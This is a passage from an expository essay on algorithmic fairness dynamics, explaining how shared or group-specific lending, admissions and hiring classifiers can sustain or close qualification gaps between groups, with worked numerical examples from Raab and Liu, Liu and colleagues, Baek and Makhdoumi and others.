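| Start | 60.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 61.8% | 21.2% | 41.5% | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
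| 2 | 62.6% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Limit | 63.4% | 22.4% | 42.9% | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Both towns improve, and the gap grows from 40 points to 41. The bank ends up accepting 58% of applicants from Town A and 30% from Town B. Nobody has treated the towns differently, and a person who moved from one to the other would have the same chance of being accepted.

A community's final rate also depends on who else is in the pool. If Town A held nine-tenths of the population, the pooled rate would start at 56%, above the balancing average, and both towns would decline, with Town B falling from 20% to 13%. If Town B held nine-tenths, its rate would rise to 39%. The odds ratio is six in both cases, and only the population shares differ. Because the bank judges the towns together, the larger town's starting rate largely determines whether the smaller town's rate rises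 or falls, even though their residents never meet.

### What the payoffs assume

That simulation has unusual payoffs, in which a borrower who fails to repay gets 5.5, more than five times as much as one who repays. Among rejected applicants, however, the qualified get 0.5 and the unqualified only 0.1. Qualification therefore spreads mainly because rejected unqualified people see that their qualified neighbours are better off and imitate them. It declines because some qualified people imitate the 15% of unqualified neighbours who got loans.

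The incentive to qualify defined earlier, w × (TPR − FPR), doesn't fit this case, because acceptance is worth 0.5 to a qualified person and 5.4 to an unqualified one. The theorems hold for any nonnegative payoffs, as long as qualified people gain from acceptance and acceptance makes some difference to unqualified people.

It is easy enough to substitute the payoffs used in the rest of the running example. Let acceptance be worth 1 to anybody, let qualifying cost 0.4, and let k be 1. A qualified person then gets 0.6 if the bank accepts them and −0.4 if it doesn't, while an unqualified person gets 1 or 0. (To satisfy the rule against negative payoffs one can add 0.4 to all four. That changes the pace of imitation and leaves the balance points alone.) W1 now equals W0 when

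TPR − FPR = 0.4.

Because the incentive is hump-shaped, it equals the cost at two thresholds, 1.22 and −1.22, which correspond to pooled qualification rates of about 8% and 92%. Between these rates the incentive exceeds the cost and qualification spreads. Below 8% and above 92%, qualification recedes. The pooled rate is therefore stable near 92%, and the rate near 8% is a tipping point.

We can predict which case applies by comparing payoffs at the two extremes. When hardly anyone in the region is qualified, the bank rejects nearly everybody, so the relevant comparison is between the payoffs of qualified and unqualified people after a rejection. When nearly everyone is qualified, the bank accepts nearly everybody, so we compare their payoffs after an acceptance instead. With scores like those in the running example, a stable average below 100% can exist only if unqualified people do better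 than qualified people after an acceptance.

| Case | Payoffs if rejected (qualified, unqualified) | Payoffs if accepted (qualified, unqualified) | Balancing averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raab and Liu's simulation | 0.5, 0.1 | 1.0, 5.5 | 43%, stable |
| Qualifying costs 0.4 | −0.4, 0 | 0.6, 1 | 8%, unstable; 92%, stable |
| The same cost, but acceptance is worth only 0.3 to the unqualified | −0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.3 | 8%, unstable |

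The last row describes a lender whose customers are harmed when they default, perhaps by penalties and a ruined credit record. Towns that start at 60% and 20% qualified then both approach full qualification, and the gap disappears. Raab and Liu's appendices include cases like this, with only an unstable average, and cases with both stable and unstable averages.

So persistence depends on whether people who get accepted without being qualified seem to their neighbours to do better than people who went to the trouble of qualifying. That is plausible for a job where nobody can measure individual performance, or for a loan where the lender has little recourse against the borrower. It is much less plausible for a course that unqualified students fail at their own expense.

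A shared rule also makes communities near the tipping point rise or fall together. In the second case, towns that start at 12% and 2% average 7%, and both fall to zero, although the first would have risen in a pool of its own. Towns that start at 20% and 2% average 11%, and both rise, with the second reaching about 85%.

### How large a gap has to be to count

Towns that start at 60% and 20% settle at 97.5% and 86.5% under the payoffs in the second row. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 11, but the odds ratio remains six.

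| Measure | At the start | Raab and Liu's payoffs | Qualifying costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rates | 60% and 20% | 63% and 22% | 97.5% and 86.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 41 | 11 |
| Town A's qualified share divided by Town B's | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Town B's unqualified share divided by Town A's | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Whether the gap in the last column has persisted depends on the measure. In percentage points, it has fallen by almost three-quarters. But unqualified people used to be twice as common in Town B as in Town A, and they are now more than five times as common.

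Raab and Liu measure disparity as the difference between qualification rates. Their theorem guarantees that this difference stays above zero but sets no larger minimum. If the cost of qualifying were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the stable average would be 99%, and the same two towns would end up at 99.7% and 98.2%. This permanent gap of 1.5 points satisfies the theorem, as does one of 41 points.

Percentage points are the better measure of what applicants experience. Under a shared threshold, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates is the difference between their qualification rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This gap is 28 points with Raab and Liu's payoffs and about 4 points when qualifying costs 0.4. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) use the same relationship to bound how unfair a fixed classifier can become as qualification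 rates drift. For two groups, they bound the growth of the acceptance gap by multiplying how much each group's qualification rate changes by that group's (TPR − FPR) and adding the results. In the replicator model, the bound is accurate when the groups' acceptance rates move in opposite directions and too pessimistic when they move together, as they always do under a fixed shared threshold.

Two applicants with the same score, one from each town, differ by a factor of six in their odds of being qualified, however many rounds have passed. So even where the shared rule has made the gap in qualification small, an applicant's town still helps predict whether they are qualified after accounting for the score, which makes group-specific rules tempting.

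### How much depends on copying

The constant odds ratio holds under more copying rules than the replicator equation does. Fontanari shows that the equation fails if the chance of copying is not proportional to the difference in payoffs. An example is the Fermi rule, under which people sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse. But as long as people look at random neighbours and react to payoffs, the net movement in a town is still s(1 − s) multiplied by a number that depends only on the payoffs and the shared threshold, so the number is the same in every town. In continuous time the odds in all towns therefore still grow or shrink at the same rate, though the average may settle at a different level.

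The pace of retraining also affects the average. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) applies replicator equations to institutions as well as to the people they judge, and varies how fast institutions adapt. The speed affects which equilibrium the system reaches, but not where the equilibria are or whether they are stable. In the baseline scenario, a fivefold increase in speed raised the share of starting points that led to the institutions' least preferred outcome from 30% to 52%. Speed is less of a factor in Raab and Liu's model because the bank's threshold is always up to date, but a slower bank could end up on the other side of a tipping point.

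The result would not hold if people made up their own minds instead of imitating others. Weibull describes evolutionary models as combining selection, which favours some behaviours over others, with a source of new variety, such as experiments and mistakes. The replicator equation contains only selection. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which applies the equation to political behaviour, notes that a behaviour absent at the start remains absent. In the bank's region, a town with no qualified residents would still have none however generous the loans became. Raab and Liu exclude this case by assumption.

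Even a little independent judgment eventually closes the gap, but slowly. Suppose the two towns have settled at 63% and 22%, and that in each round 1% of residents ignore their neighbours and decide for themselves, with a 43% chance of choosing to qualify in either town. The average of the two rates stays about the same, while the gap shrinks by 1% of its current size each round and so takes 69 rounds to halve. That is 69 years if a round is a year's intake of loan applicants. If a round is a generation, the gap is practically permanent.

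Raab and Liu also examine a Markov model, in which a person's chance of becoming or remaining qualified doesn't depend on how common qualification is around them. Gaps cannot persist in this model. If, in a given round, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability a and a qualified person lapses with probability b, and both probabilities are the same in the two towns, the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it would fall by 30% every round.

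How long a gap lasts under a shared rule thus depends largely on how many people copy others and how many decide alone, which the derivations can't determine. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* states that none of the studies it draws on tests the proportional-imitation rule itself.

There is somewhat more evidence on another assumption, that qualification rates change over time while the distributions of scores among qualified and unqualified people stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared US census data from 2014 and 2018, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for qualification. Within states, the share of people above that line had changed much more than characteristics such as education and occupation. This pattern fits the model, but ordinary wage growth would produce some of it even without imitation, because the $50,000 line is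 fixed.

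## One classifier for two groups that show qualification differently

A shared rule can also sustain a gap even among people who weigh the effort of qualifying against the reward, if qualified people in the two groups present different evidence. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example from lending. Applicants in formal employment can show steady income and tax returns, while gig workers have irregular earnings and must rely on evidence such as cash flows. A classifier that suits the first kind of evidence makes more mistakes about gig workers, which gives them less reason to qualify. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting gap can be permanent even if the institution could judge each group perfectly with a separate classifier.

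### Two dividing lines

In the main case, each group's features form a round, normally distributed cloud of points. A straight line through the cloud's centre separates everyone who is qualified from everyone who is not. The two groups have different lines.

Suppose a bank sees two features, regularity of income (x) and cash flow (y), both measured from the average. Salaried workers are qualified if x is above zero, and gig workers if x + y is above zero. The boundary lines, x = 0 and x + y = 0, are 45 degrees apart. An applicant with x = −1 and y = 2 is qualified as a gig worker but not as a salaried worker.

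The bank has to use one line for everybody. If that line is θ degrees away from a group's own line, the bank misjudges everyone in the wedges between the two, which contain a share a = θ/180 of the group's qualified members and the same share of its unqualified members. So

TPR = 1 − a, FPR = a, and the incentive to qualify is w(1 − 2a).

If the bank uses the salaried workers' line, a is 0 for salaried workers and they get the full incentive w. For gig workers, a is 45/180, or one quarter, so the bank accepts 75% of the qualified ones and 25% of the unqualified ones. This cuts gig workers' incentive to w/2.

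### Why the bank takes a side

Let the bank gain p from a right acceptance and lose c from a wrong one. In a group with qualification rate s, its profit per member is

p s (1 − a) − c (1 − s) a = p s − a [c + (p − c) s].

The term in square brackets is the bank's loss from moving away from that group's line. If p is greater than c, this loss is larger for the group with more qualified members. Between the two lines, each degree toward one group's line is a degree away from the other's. If the groups are the same size, the bank therefore gains by turning all the way to the more qualified group's line.

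The table shows the results when p is 2, c is 1, acceptance is worth 0.8 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Profits are what the bank earns after people have responded.

| Line in use | Salaried workers qualified | Gig workers qualified | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers' line | 80% | 40% | 1.025 |
| Halfway between | 60% | 60% | 1.000 |
| Gig workers' line | 40% | 80% | 1.025 |

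All three outcomes reproduce themselves, but the equal one is unstable. When the two groups' qualification rates are exactly equal, every line in the arc is equally good for the bank, so it stays at the halfway line only if it happens to break the tie that way. If 61% of salaried workers and 60% of gig workers are qualified, the bank moves to the salaried workers' line, and in the next round the rates are 80% and 40%, widening the gap from one percentage point to 40. The bank has no reason to go back, since it earns slightly more in the unequal outcome.

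Liu and colleagues assume groups of equal size. If the groups are unequal, the loss from moving away from each group's line must be multiplied by that group's size. In this example the loss per member is always between 1 and 2, so if one group has more than twice as many members as the other, the classifier uses the larger group's line whatever the qualification rates are.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a related result by Siniscalchi and Veronesi. If academic referees favour young researchers with characteristics like their own, even mild differences between groups create a lasting bias toward the group that was larger at the start. Successful researchers from the smaller group perpetuate this bias because the referees selected them for resembling the larger group.

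### When wrong acceptances cost more

If c is greater than p, the bank loses more by moving away from the line for the group with fewer qualified members, so it uses that group's line. Suppose p is 1, c is 2, and 80% of salaried workers and 40% of gig workers are qualified. The bank switches to the gig workers' line, and the rates become 40% for salaried workers and 80% for gig workers. It then switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The gap is 40 percentage points in every round, but each group is ahead half the time.

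Many lenders are probably in this position, because a default can cost them most of the loan while a repayment earns only interest. The swings are so large because everyone chooses again each round. If only a tenth of each group did, and the rates started equal, the gap would stay within about 4 points. So the permanent gap in this model is mainly a concern for institutions that lose more by missing a good applicant than by taking a bad one.

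### How far the groups are symmetric

The two groups have the same costs, reward and way of responding, and a perfect classifier exists for each. Rotating the feature space by 45 degrees turns one group into the other, so neither is harder to classify and neither starts with an advantage. Liu and colleagues call them identical "up to a change in the representation of the space".

Salaried workers and gig workers are not structurally identical in the strict sense, because the qualified workers in each group have different distributions of features. In Coate and Loury's model, group membership is informative only when qualification rates differ. Here it is informative even when the rates are equal, because the same values of x and y can indicate that a worker is qualified in one group and unqualified in the other.

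Equalized odds also has an effect here, because a shared rule no longer satisfies it automatically. The salaried workers' line violates it, and a bank that had to satisfy it with a single line would use the halfway one. Both groups would then end up at 60%, down from 80% for the group that had been ahead.

### Does it have to be a straight line?

The Gaussian result depends heavily on the kind of classifier the bank may use. A more flexible group-blind classifier could accept anyone who passes either line. At rates of 80% and 40%, the bank earns 1.10 per applicant with this rule, more than with any single line. The rule accepts all qualified people and a quarter of unqualified people in both groups, so both rates move to 60% and stay there. The gap can persist under a flexible classifier, but in fewer cases. For example, if acceptance is worth 0.5 and p is 1.75 times c, rates of 50% and 25%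 persist even when the bank may use any group-blind rule.

The result also requires many borderline applicants. Suppose instead that few people are close to their own group's line, so the share the bank misjudges rises with the square of the angle but is still a quarter at 45 degrees. Small departures from a group's line then cause few errors, and the bank prefers a compromise between the two lines. With the payoffs in the table, rates of 80% and 40% would become 72% and 67% after one round and soon be equal.

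Flexibility does not help when the institution sees only one score. Liu and colleagues consider a case in which members of one group are qualified if they score above 0.4 and those of the other if they score above 0.8. Scores are spread evenly on each side of these cut-offs, the groups are the same size, right and wrong acceptances matter equally, and acceptance is worth 0.6. Costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

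If the institution sets its threshold at 0.4, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second qualify. If it sets the threshold at 0.8, the rates are 20% and 60%. Both outcomes are stable, but the one in which 43% of each group qualifies is not. At 0.4 the second group is disfavoured, and the institution accepts half of its unqualified members. At 0.8 the first group is disfavoured, and the institution rejects two-thirds of its qualified members. Both outcomes are possible only if acceptance is worth between about 0.55 and 0.69. Below that range only the 0.8 threshold is stable, and above it only the 0.4 threshold is.

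In an article for Microsoft Research, Liu illustrates this case with college admissions. Qualified students score above 1200 on the SAT in one group and above 1500 in the other. The college starts with a threshold of 1400. Students in the first group have less reason to prepare, so fewer qualified applicants score between 1200 and 1500, and the college raises its threshold to 1500. The test favours one group, so the groups are not symmetric even up to relabelling.

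### A separate classifier for each group

The obvious remedy is to give each group its own classifier. Liu and colleagues prove that when a perfect classifier exists for every group, separate classifiers bring each group to G(w), the highest possible qualification rate, and no group does worse than under a shared classifier. In the example, both groups reach 80% and the bank's profit rises to 1.60 per applicant.

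This guarantee does not hold when the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap within a group. They overlap in the running example, where separate thresholds could keep a group stuck at 10%.

Real lending is much closer to the overlapping case. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) studied 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They trained one risk model with race and gender and one without either. The model without race and gender underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Using the model that included them would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 for men, and raised them by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for the other racial and ethnic groups.

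Given one borrower who defaults and one who repays, the model without race and gender rates the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, and the model with them does so 66.7% of the time. Two groups with dividing lines 45 degrees apart would show a far larger improvement. The platform had to estimate race and gender from names and locations, which may hide some of the difference. Still, these figures suggest that the groups' dividing lines are close together and that every group is far from perfectly classifiable.

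Separate models can also widen access. In *Equitable AI Challenge*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) trained credit models on transactions from a delivery app. They report preliminary evidence that separate models for men and women give more women credit without making the lender's portfolio worse. They could observe repayment only among people the lender had approved. Neither study measured whether more people would later qualify.

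This remedy is mostly unavailable in US lending because, as Coots and colleagues point out, the law forbids underwriting by race or gender. An exception for special-purpose credit programs has narrowed. A rule in effect since July 2026 bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria in such programs, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

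### Simulations with credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested separate classifiers on overlapping scores in a simulation with real credit-score distributions. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which used the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 people. (Liu and colleagues describe these as 301,536 scores, but about a fifth of the people had no score.) The simulation counts people as unqualified if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the 18 to 24 months after June 2003. For each group of borrowers (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), Liu and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to the scores of those who repaid and another to the scores of those who did not. The two curves overlap substantially in every group.

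Only these curves come from data. The simulation assumes that people decide whether to acquire the means to repay, and Liu and colleagues chose the costs of doing so. They warn against treating the results as policy recommendations.

With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate classifiers raised the final qualification rates of White and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. All the changes were smaller than 3 percentage points.

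The effects were much larger when costs clustered around two values. For this experiment, Liu and colleagues used only the Asian and Hispanic groups and picked costs that gave one of them several stable rates under a separate classifier. The Hispanic group had several stable rates when the clusters were at 0.57 and 0.74, and the Asian group did when they were at 0.57 and 0.63. If the initial qualification rate was too low or too high, one group ended up far less qualified with separate classifiers than with a shared one. A high initial rate can be harmful because the lender then accepts nearly everyone. Since Liu and colleagues selected the costs to produce several stable rates, the experiment shows that the trap is possible with realistic score curves, but not how often it occurs.

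### Subsidizing the cost of qualifying

Liu and colleagues also consider making it cheaper to qualify, for example by subsidizing tuition. They distinguish this from subsidizing test preparation, which may raise a person's score without making them more qualified.

Subsidies matter most when one group faces higher costs. Suppose that in the 45-degree example, with p = 2 and c = 1, gig workers' costs range from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1. Under their own line, 32% of gig workers would qualify, compared with 40% of salaried workers under that line. The bank therefore always returns to the salaried workers' line, and the rates settle at 80% for salaried workers and 16% for gig workers. A subsidy that lowers the top of the gig workers' cost range to 1.6 raises their rate to 25%. The bank could then also keep using the gig workers' line, with 50% of them qualified, but the subsidy alone does not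 make it switch to that line.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when scores overlap, a subsidy creates a new self-confirming rate above the old one, but they do not prove that the group will reach it or stay there. In their credit-score simulation, they varied the average cost for Black borrowers and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lower costs raised the Black group's final rate under both shared and separate classifiers, although large subsidies reduced other groups' rates. But once the average cost fell below 0.35, further reductions lowered the Black group's rate. With separate classifiers and an average cost of 0.30, that rate kept cycling instead of settling.

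The running example can produce such a cycle. Suppose that 20% of a group can qualify for free, 50% at a cost of 0.5 and 30% only at a cost above 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and the group has settled at a qualification rate of 70%. A subsidy then lowers the cost to 0.5 for most of the last 30%, so that 95% of the group would qualify if the incentive were above 0.5, and in the next round 95% do. The institution now accepts almost everyone, the incentive falls to 0.31, and only the 20% who can qualify for free do so. With so few qualified, the institution becomes selective again, the incentive rises to 0.58, and 95% qualify once more. The qualification rate averages 57.5% over the cycle, compared with 70% before the subsidy.

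Like the cycle between the two lines, this depends on the whole group choosing again each round. If only a tenth of its members did, the rate would move between about 80% and 87%, and the subsidy would succeed.

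## How chance and learning can separate groups that start equal

Each gap so far has begun with some difference between the groups, if only a single percentage point. Chance can supply that difference. Even if everyone has the same prospects, two groups will seldom have exactly the same number of qualified members. Whether the difference lasts depends on what happens next. (Under imitation with a shared threshold, nothing pulls the groups back together.)

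### Chance under an even-handed rule

In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model a college with places for a share α of the population, where α is less than half. The population consists of two groups of equal size, and each person is either a high type (qualified) or a low type. The college identifies each person's type without error. It admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types, at equal rates across groups. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that puts merit first, satisfies equalized odds and fills every place.

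A person who attends college is a high type in the next generation with probability p. A rejected high type stays a high type with a much smaller probability q, and a rejected low type stays low. On average, both groups end up with a share αp of high types, whatever share they start with. If α is 0.3 and p is 0.9, that share is 27%.

At that point the college has more places than there are high types, so some places go to low types. The group that is behind has more low types and therefore gets more of these places, which helps it catch up. Near the long-run rate, the gap is multiplied in each generation by

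p(1 − α) / (1 − αp).

With the numbers above, this is 0.86, so a gap halves in about five generations. If p were 0.99, halving would take about 48 generations, because a group keeps almost all of its lead when college almost guarantees success.

Chance keeps creating new gaps. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 100 generations with places for a tenth of the population. The gap is at its maximum when all the high types belong to one group. The largest gap was close to half that maximum in groups of 100 and near the maximum in groups of ten. In very large groups, individual luck averages out and the gaps almost vanish. Chance alone therefore matters more for a fellowship with a few recipients than for a national university system. The gaps it creates are real gaps in qualification, but they fade, and either group may be ahead next time.

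### When being ahead brings a small advantage

The gap lasts if the leading group gets what Pokharel and colleagues call an affinity advantage. Rejected members of whichever group has more high types become or remain high types with an extra probability ε, perhaps because successful members help them find work. Solving the model's equations for α = 0.3, p = 0.9 and q = 0 gives these long-run shares of high types:

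| Affinity advantage ε | Leading group | Trailing group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% |

The extra high types in the leading group take places that would otherwise have gone to low types, and the trailing group relied on those places to catch up. Once ε reaches 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α), which is 0.15 here, no places are left for low types and the trailing group disappears from the college.

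A second simulation replaced the two types with a continuous measure of ability. It followed two groups of 500 people, whose abilities initially had a standard deviation of 1, for 500 generations. Without an affinity advantage, each group got about half the places. When rejected members of the leading group gained an average of 0.06 in ability per generation, that group got about 60% of places, and with gains of 0.24 or more it often got over 70%. Adding places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. These small gains accumulated because children inherited their parents' ability in full, apart from random variation.

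The results also depend on the leading group getting the whole advantage however narrow its lead. If the advantage were proportional to the lead, the groups in the table's example would return to equality after small disturbances unless each percentage point of lead added about 0.2 points or more to rejected members' chances. The results depend on group size too. In groups of 100, chance typically produces gaps of about 5 points, as large as the lasting gap for ε = 0.01, so the lead would often switch between groups. In large groups, chance opens only a tiny gap, but the advantage then enlarges it and chance is very unlikely to reverse it.

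### Employers that learn from the people they hire

A gap can also arise because an employer gets better at judging the groups it hires from. Phelps assumed that one group's scores were noisier than the other's. In Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, the noise depends on past hiring. New employees show the firm which applicants do well, and they may later help it judge people with similar backgrounds. This knowledge goes out of date, so in the basic model only the previous round's hires affect the noise.

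Suppose that skill is normally distributed in every group, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is skill plus an error with variance v. By Phelps's formula, the firm's best estimate of an applicant's skill is the score divided by 1 + v. If the firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above 1, the share it hires is

q = 1 − Φ(√(1 + v)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Since noise pulls estimates toward the average, fewer applicants clear a bar set above it. In the next round, v is 1/(Pq), where P measures the size of the group and Pq the number of people hired from it.

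Consider two groups with P = 20 whose initial noise variances are 3.5 and 4.5.

| Round | Hired from first group | Hired from second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Long run | 11.6% | 0% |

The tipping point is a variance of about 4.0. Below it, hiring improves the firm's judgment enough to sustain more hiring, while above it the firm hires too few people to stop its judgment from getting worse. Smaller groups are worse off because the same hiring rate yields fewer examples. With P = 12, the tipping point is about 2.0 and the long-run hiring rate is 6.7%. With P = 10, hiring falls to zero from any starting point.

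In this version, the two groups always have identical skills, and only their chances of being hired differ. Baek and Makhdoumi also study a version in which applicants can raise their skill through effort. Members of the group that the firm still hires make some effort, while effort in the other group falls toward zero. The gap in hiring then creates a gap in qualification, and both persist.

The direction of the feedback depends on how selective the firm is. If its bar were below the average, noise would pull estimates above the bar and the firm would hire more people from the group it knew less about. When groups compete for a fixed number of jobs and there are few enough jobs, the group with the lower initial hiring rate ends up with none. If there are enough jobs for close to half of all applicants, equally large groups with nearly equal hiring rates can converge.

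Baek and Makhdoumi tested the idea by simulating a firm that used linear regression to predict applicants' skill from ten features. Each round, the firm retrained its model on the latest hires from 5,000 applicants. With perfect knowledge, it would have hired 30%. After 100 rounds, every run ended either with no hiring or with a hiring rate between 20.0% and 25.1%, and runs that began with more data were more likely to keep hiring. Hiring stopped in large part because of a standard setting called regularization, which shrinks predictions toward the average when data are scarce. A firm whose model treated scarce data differently might not stop hiring.

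### Why a strong intervention can outlast a long one

For the group with P = 20, the firm crosses the tipping point if it hires more than about 1.2% of applicants in one round. Suppose hiring has stopped and a rule requires the firm to hire 2% of applicants for a single round. The noise variance falls to 2.5, and hiring then grows without the rule. If the rule instead requires 1% in each of 50 rounds, the variance stays at 5 and hiring collapses again when the rule ends, even though the firm has hired 25 times as many people in total.

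For this reason, Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that short, drastic interventions work better than long, mild ones. By contrast, in models where old data never lose their value, the firm learns as much from hiring 100 people at once as from hiring one person in each of 100 rounds. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the firm could also cross the tipping point by judging applicants more carefully, for instance with extra interviews.

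The strength of a hiring requirement matters more than its brevity. In another version of the model, the firm's judgment changes only gradually. If a tenth of the noise variance adjusts each round and the variance starts at 10, the firm would have to hire every applicant for nine rounds to cross the tipping point. Requiring it to hire only 1% of applicants would fail however long the rule lasted.

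More data may not help if existing employees distort the evidence. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies hiring committees whose members favour people like themselves. Suppose the perceived value of a group's members is their true value multiplied by the group's share of past hires. If two groups both have a true value of 0.5 but make up 60% and 40% of past hires, the committee sees values of 0.3 and 0.2. Standard learning programs can therefore settle permanently on one group, sometimes the worse one, although nobody's true value changes. Faw and colleagues propose hiring from each group in turn and dropping a group only on clear evidence. Taking turns keeps the groups' shares similar, so the distortion affects them about equally.

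### Learning from a wrong belief about ability

Employers can also misjudge the causes of performance they observe correctly. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, assume that performance depends on ability, effort and luck. Employers hold a fixed, mistaken belief about a group's average ability, but use its results to estimate how productive its effort is. If they underestimate the group's ability, its results are better than they expected, and they conclude that its effort is unusually productive.

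That conclusion affects how closely they assess people. Closer assessment makes performance a better guide to ability, so the market rewards good results more and people work harder. To put numbers on this, let β be the productivity of effort, with a true value of 1, and let h be the intensity of assessment, between 0 and 1. With simple payoffs, a worker's effort is hβ, and employers who believe the productivity is b choose h = b²/2. If they overestimate average ability by Δ, their beliefs fit the observed results when

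b² = 1 − Δ/h.

Ability has a standard deviation of 1 in this example, so the errors in the table are small.

| Belief about average ability | Believed productivity | True effort | Believed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too low | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 too high | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The groups are equally able, but the one that employers underestimate works about 60% harder and performs better. In Coate and Loury's model, a low opinion of a group can discourage its members from qualifying. In this model, it leads employers to look more closely, which encourages effort. The group still loses if the market pays only for perceived ability, since its members earn less despite working harder. If the market also pays for effort, the pay gap may shrink or reverse, but Echenique and Li warn against taking this as proof that the prejudice has gone.

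The difference in effort lasts as long as employers' mistaken belief does. Their wrong estimate of productivity explains average performance exactly, so the results give them no reason to revise that belief. The model assumes that no other evidence ever changes their beliefs about ability, which is a strong assumption where employers can observe ability separately from effort.

Employers who overestimate a group also risk steadily lowering their estimate of its productivity. When they believe productivity is low, they assess less, which weakens effort and makes the shortfall in ability look like an even larger shortfall in productivity. In the example, if employers start out believing that productivity is below about 0.53, their estimate keeps falling until it reaches the lowest value they consider possible.

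Group-blind assessment can carry this risk where group-aware assessment does not. Suppose employers overestimate the ability of three-quarters of the workforce by 0.1 and underestimate that of the rest by 0.1. Under group-blind assessment, they treat everyone as an average worker whose ability they overestimate by 0.05. Assessment can settle at 0.44, but it can also collapse if employers initially believe productivity is below about 0.34. Under the group-aware policy, employers form a separate belief about each group but must assess all groups equally closely. They think effort in the underestimated group is more productive than it is, so assessing people always seems worthwhile, and 0.44 is the only outcome. Both policies equalize effort between the groups, but neither corrects the beliefs about ability, so the overestimated group still earns more under the group-aware policy.

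### Friends, neighbours and job contacts

Groups can also separate because people depend on those they know. Jackson (2024), in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, describes three channels: job referrals, information about opportunities, and norms of behaviour. People tend to know others like themselves, a pattern called homophily, so an advantage that passes through friends tends to stay within a group.

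Referrals alone affect outcomes but not qualification. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) presents a model in which each retiring worker refers one young person to their employer. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another have jobs, and workers refer people at random within their own group. Then 55% of young people in the first group and 33% in the second get at least one referral. The first group has twice the employment rate, but its young people are only about 1.7 times as likely to get a referral, because more of its referrals go to people who already have one.

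A gap in employment can fade over generations. Bolte and colleagues show that employment rates become equal if firms also hire from open applications and if, at equal employment rates, each group would get referrals in proportion to its size. The gap is permanent if one group favours its own members more than the other does, but then the groups do not behave identically. The gap may also last if people who expect few referrals decide that training is not worthwhile, and it then becomes a gap in qualification.

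Peers can also affect how hard it is to qualify, for instance by helping each other study. In *Group Inequality*, Bowles, Loury and Sethi (2014) identify conditions under which such effects sustain inequality even when groups have equal ability, people can borrow freely and employers don't discriminate. Under these conditions, even a negligible initial difference can grow.

In the running example, two groups of equal size face one shared threshold, and acceptance is worth 1. Each person's cost of qualifying is a personal amount, spread evenly between 0.655 and 1.155, minus 0.6 times the share of their acquaintances who are qualified. If 80% of each group is qualified, 80% will qualify in the next round. But if people know only members of their own group, each round multiplies any small gap between the groups by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A gap of one percentage point grows until, after about 20 rounds,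 everyone in one group is qualified. The other group settles near 53%.

A shared threshold no longer guarantees equality, because the groups have the same incentives to qualify but different costs. Social mixing can restore equality. If people drew half their acquaintances at random from the whole population, the gap would shrink by 40% each round and soon vanish. Bowles and colleagues likewise find that integration can make an unequal state unstable.

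Norms can separate groups even when both face the same costs. Jackson imagines students who drop out if most of their friends do and stay in school otherwise. If most friendships are within each group, everyone in one group may stay while everyone in the other drops out. A chance majority in each circle of friends is enough to start this, and then no one has a reason to change their choice alone.

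The groups may also become qualified for different occupations. *A Social Network Analysis of Occupational Segregation* (2020) models people who choose an education knowing that they will find work through contacts who are mostly from their own group. Each group then tends to specialize in one occupation, and if one occupation is better, the group in it has higher payoffs and less unemployment. But total employment is higher under segregation because people's contacts are in the occupation they trained for. If the wage gap is small, a planner who wants to maximize overall welfare would leave the segregation in place.

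## What equal acceptance rates do to the incentive to qualify

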